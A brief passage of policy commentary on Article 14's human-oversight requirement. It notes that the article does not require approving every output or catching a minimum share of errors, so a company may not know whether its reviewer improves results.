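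Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a company could comply by reviewing a weekly sample or providing a stop button if that suited the risk. It also does not set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A company could therefore appoint a trained and well-informed reviewer with the power to overrule the model, and still not know whether the reviewer's decisions make the results better or worse.
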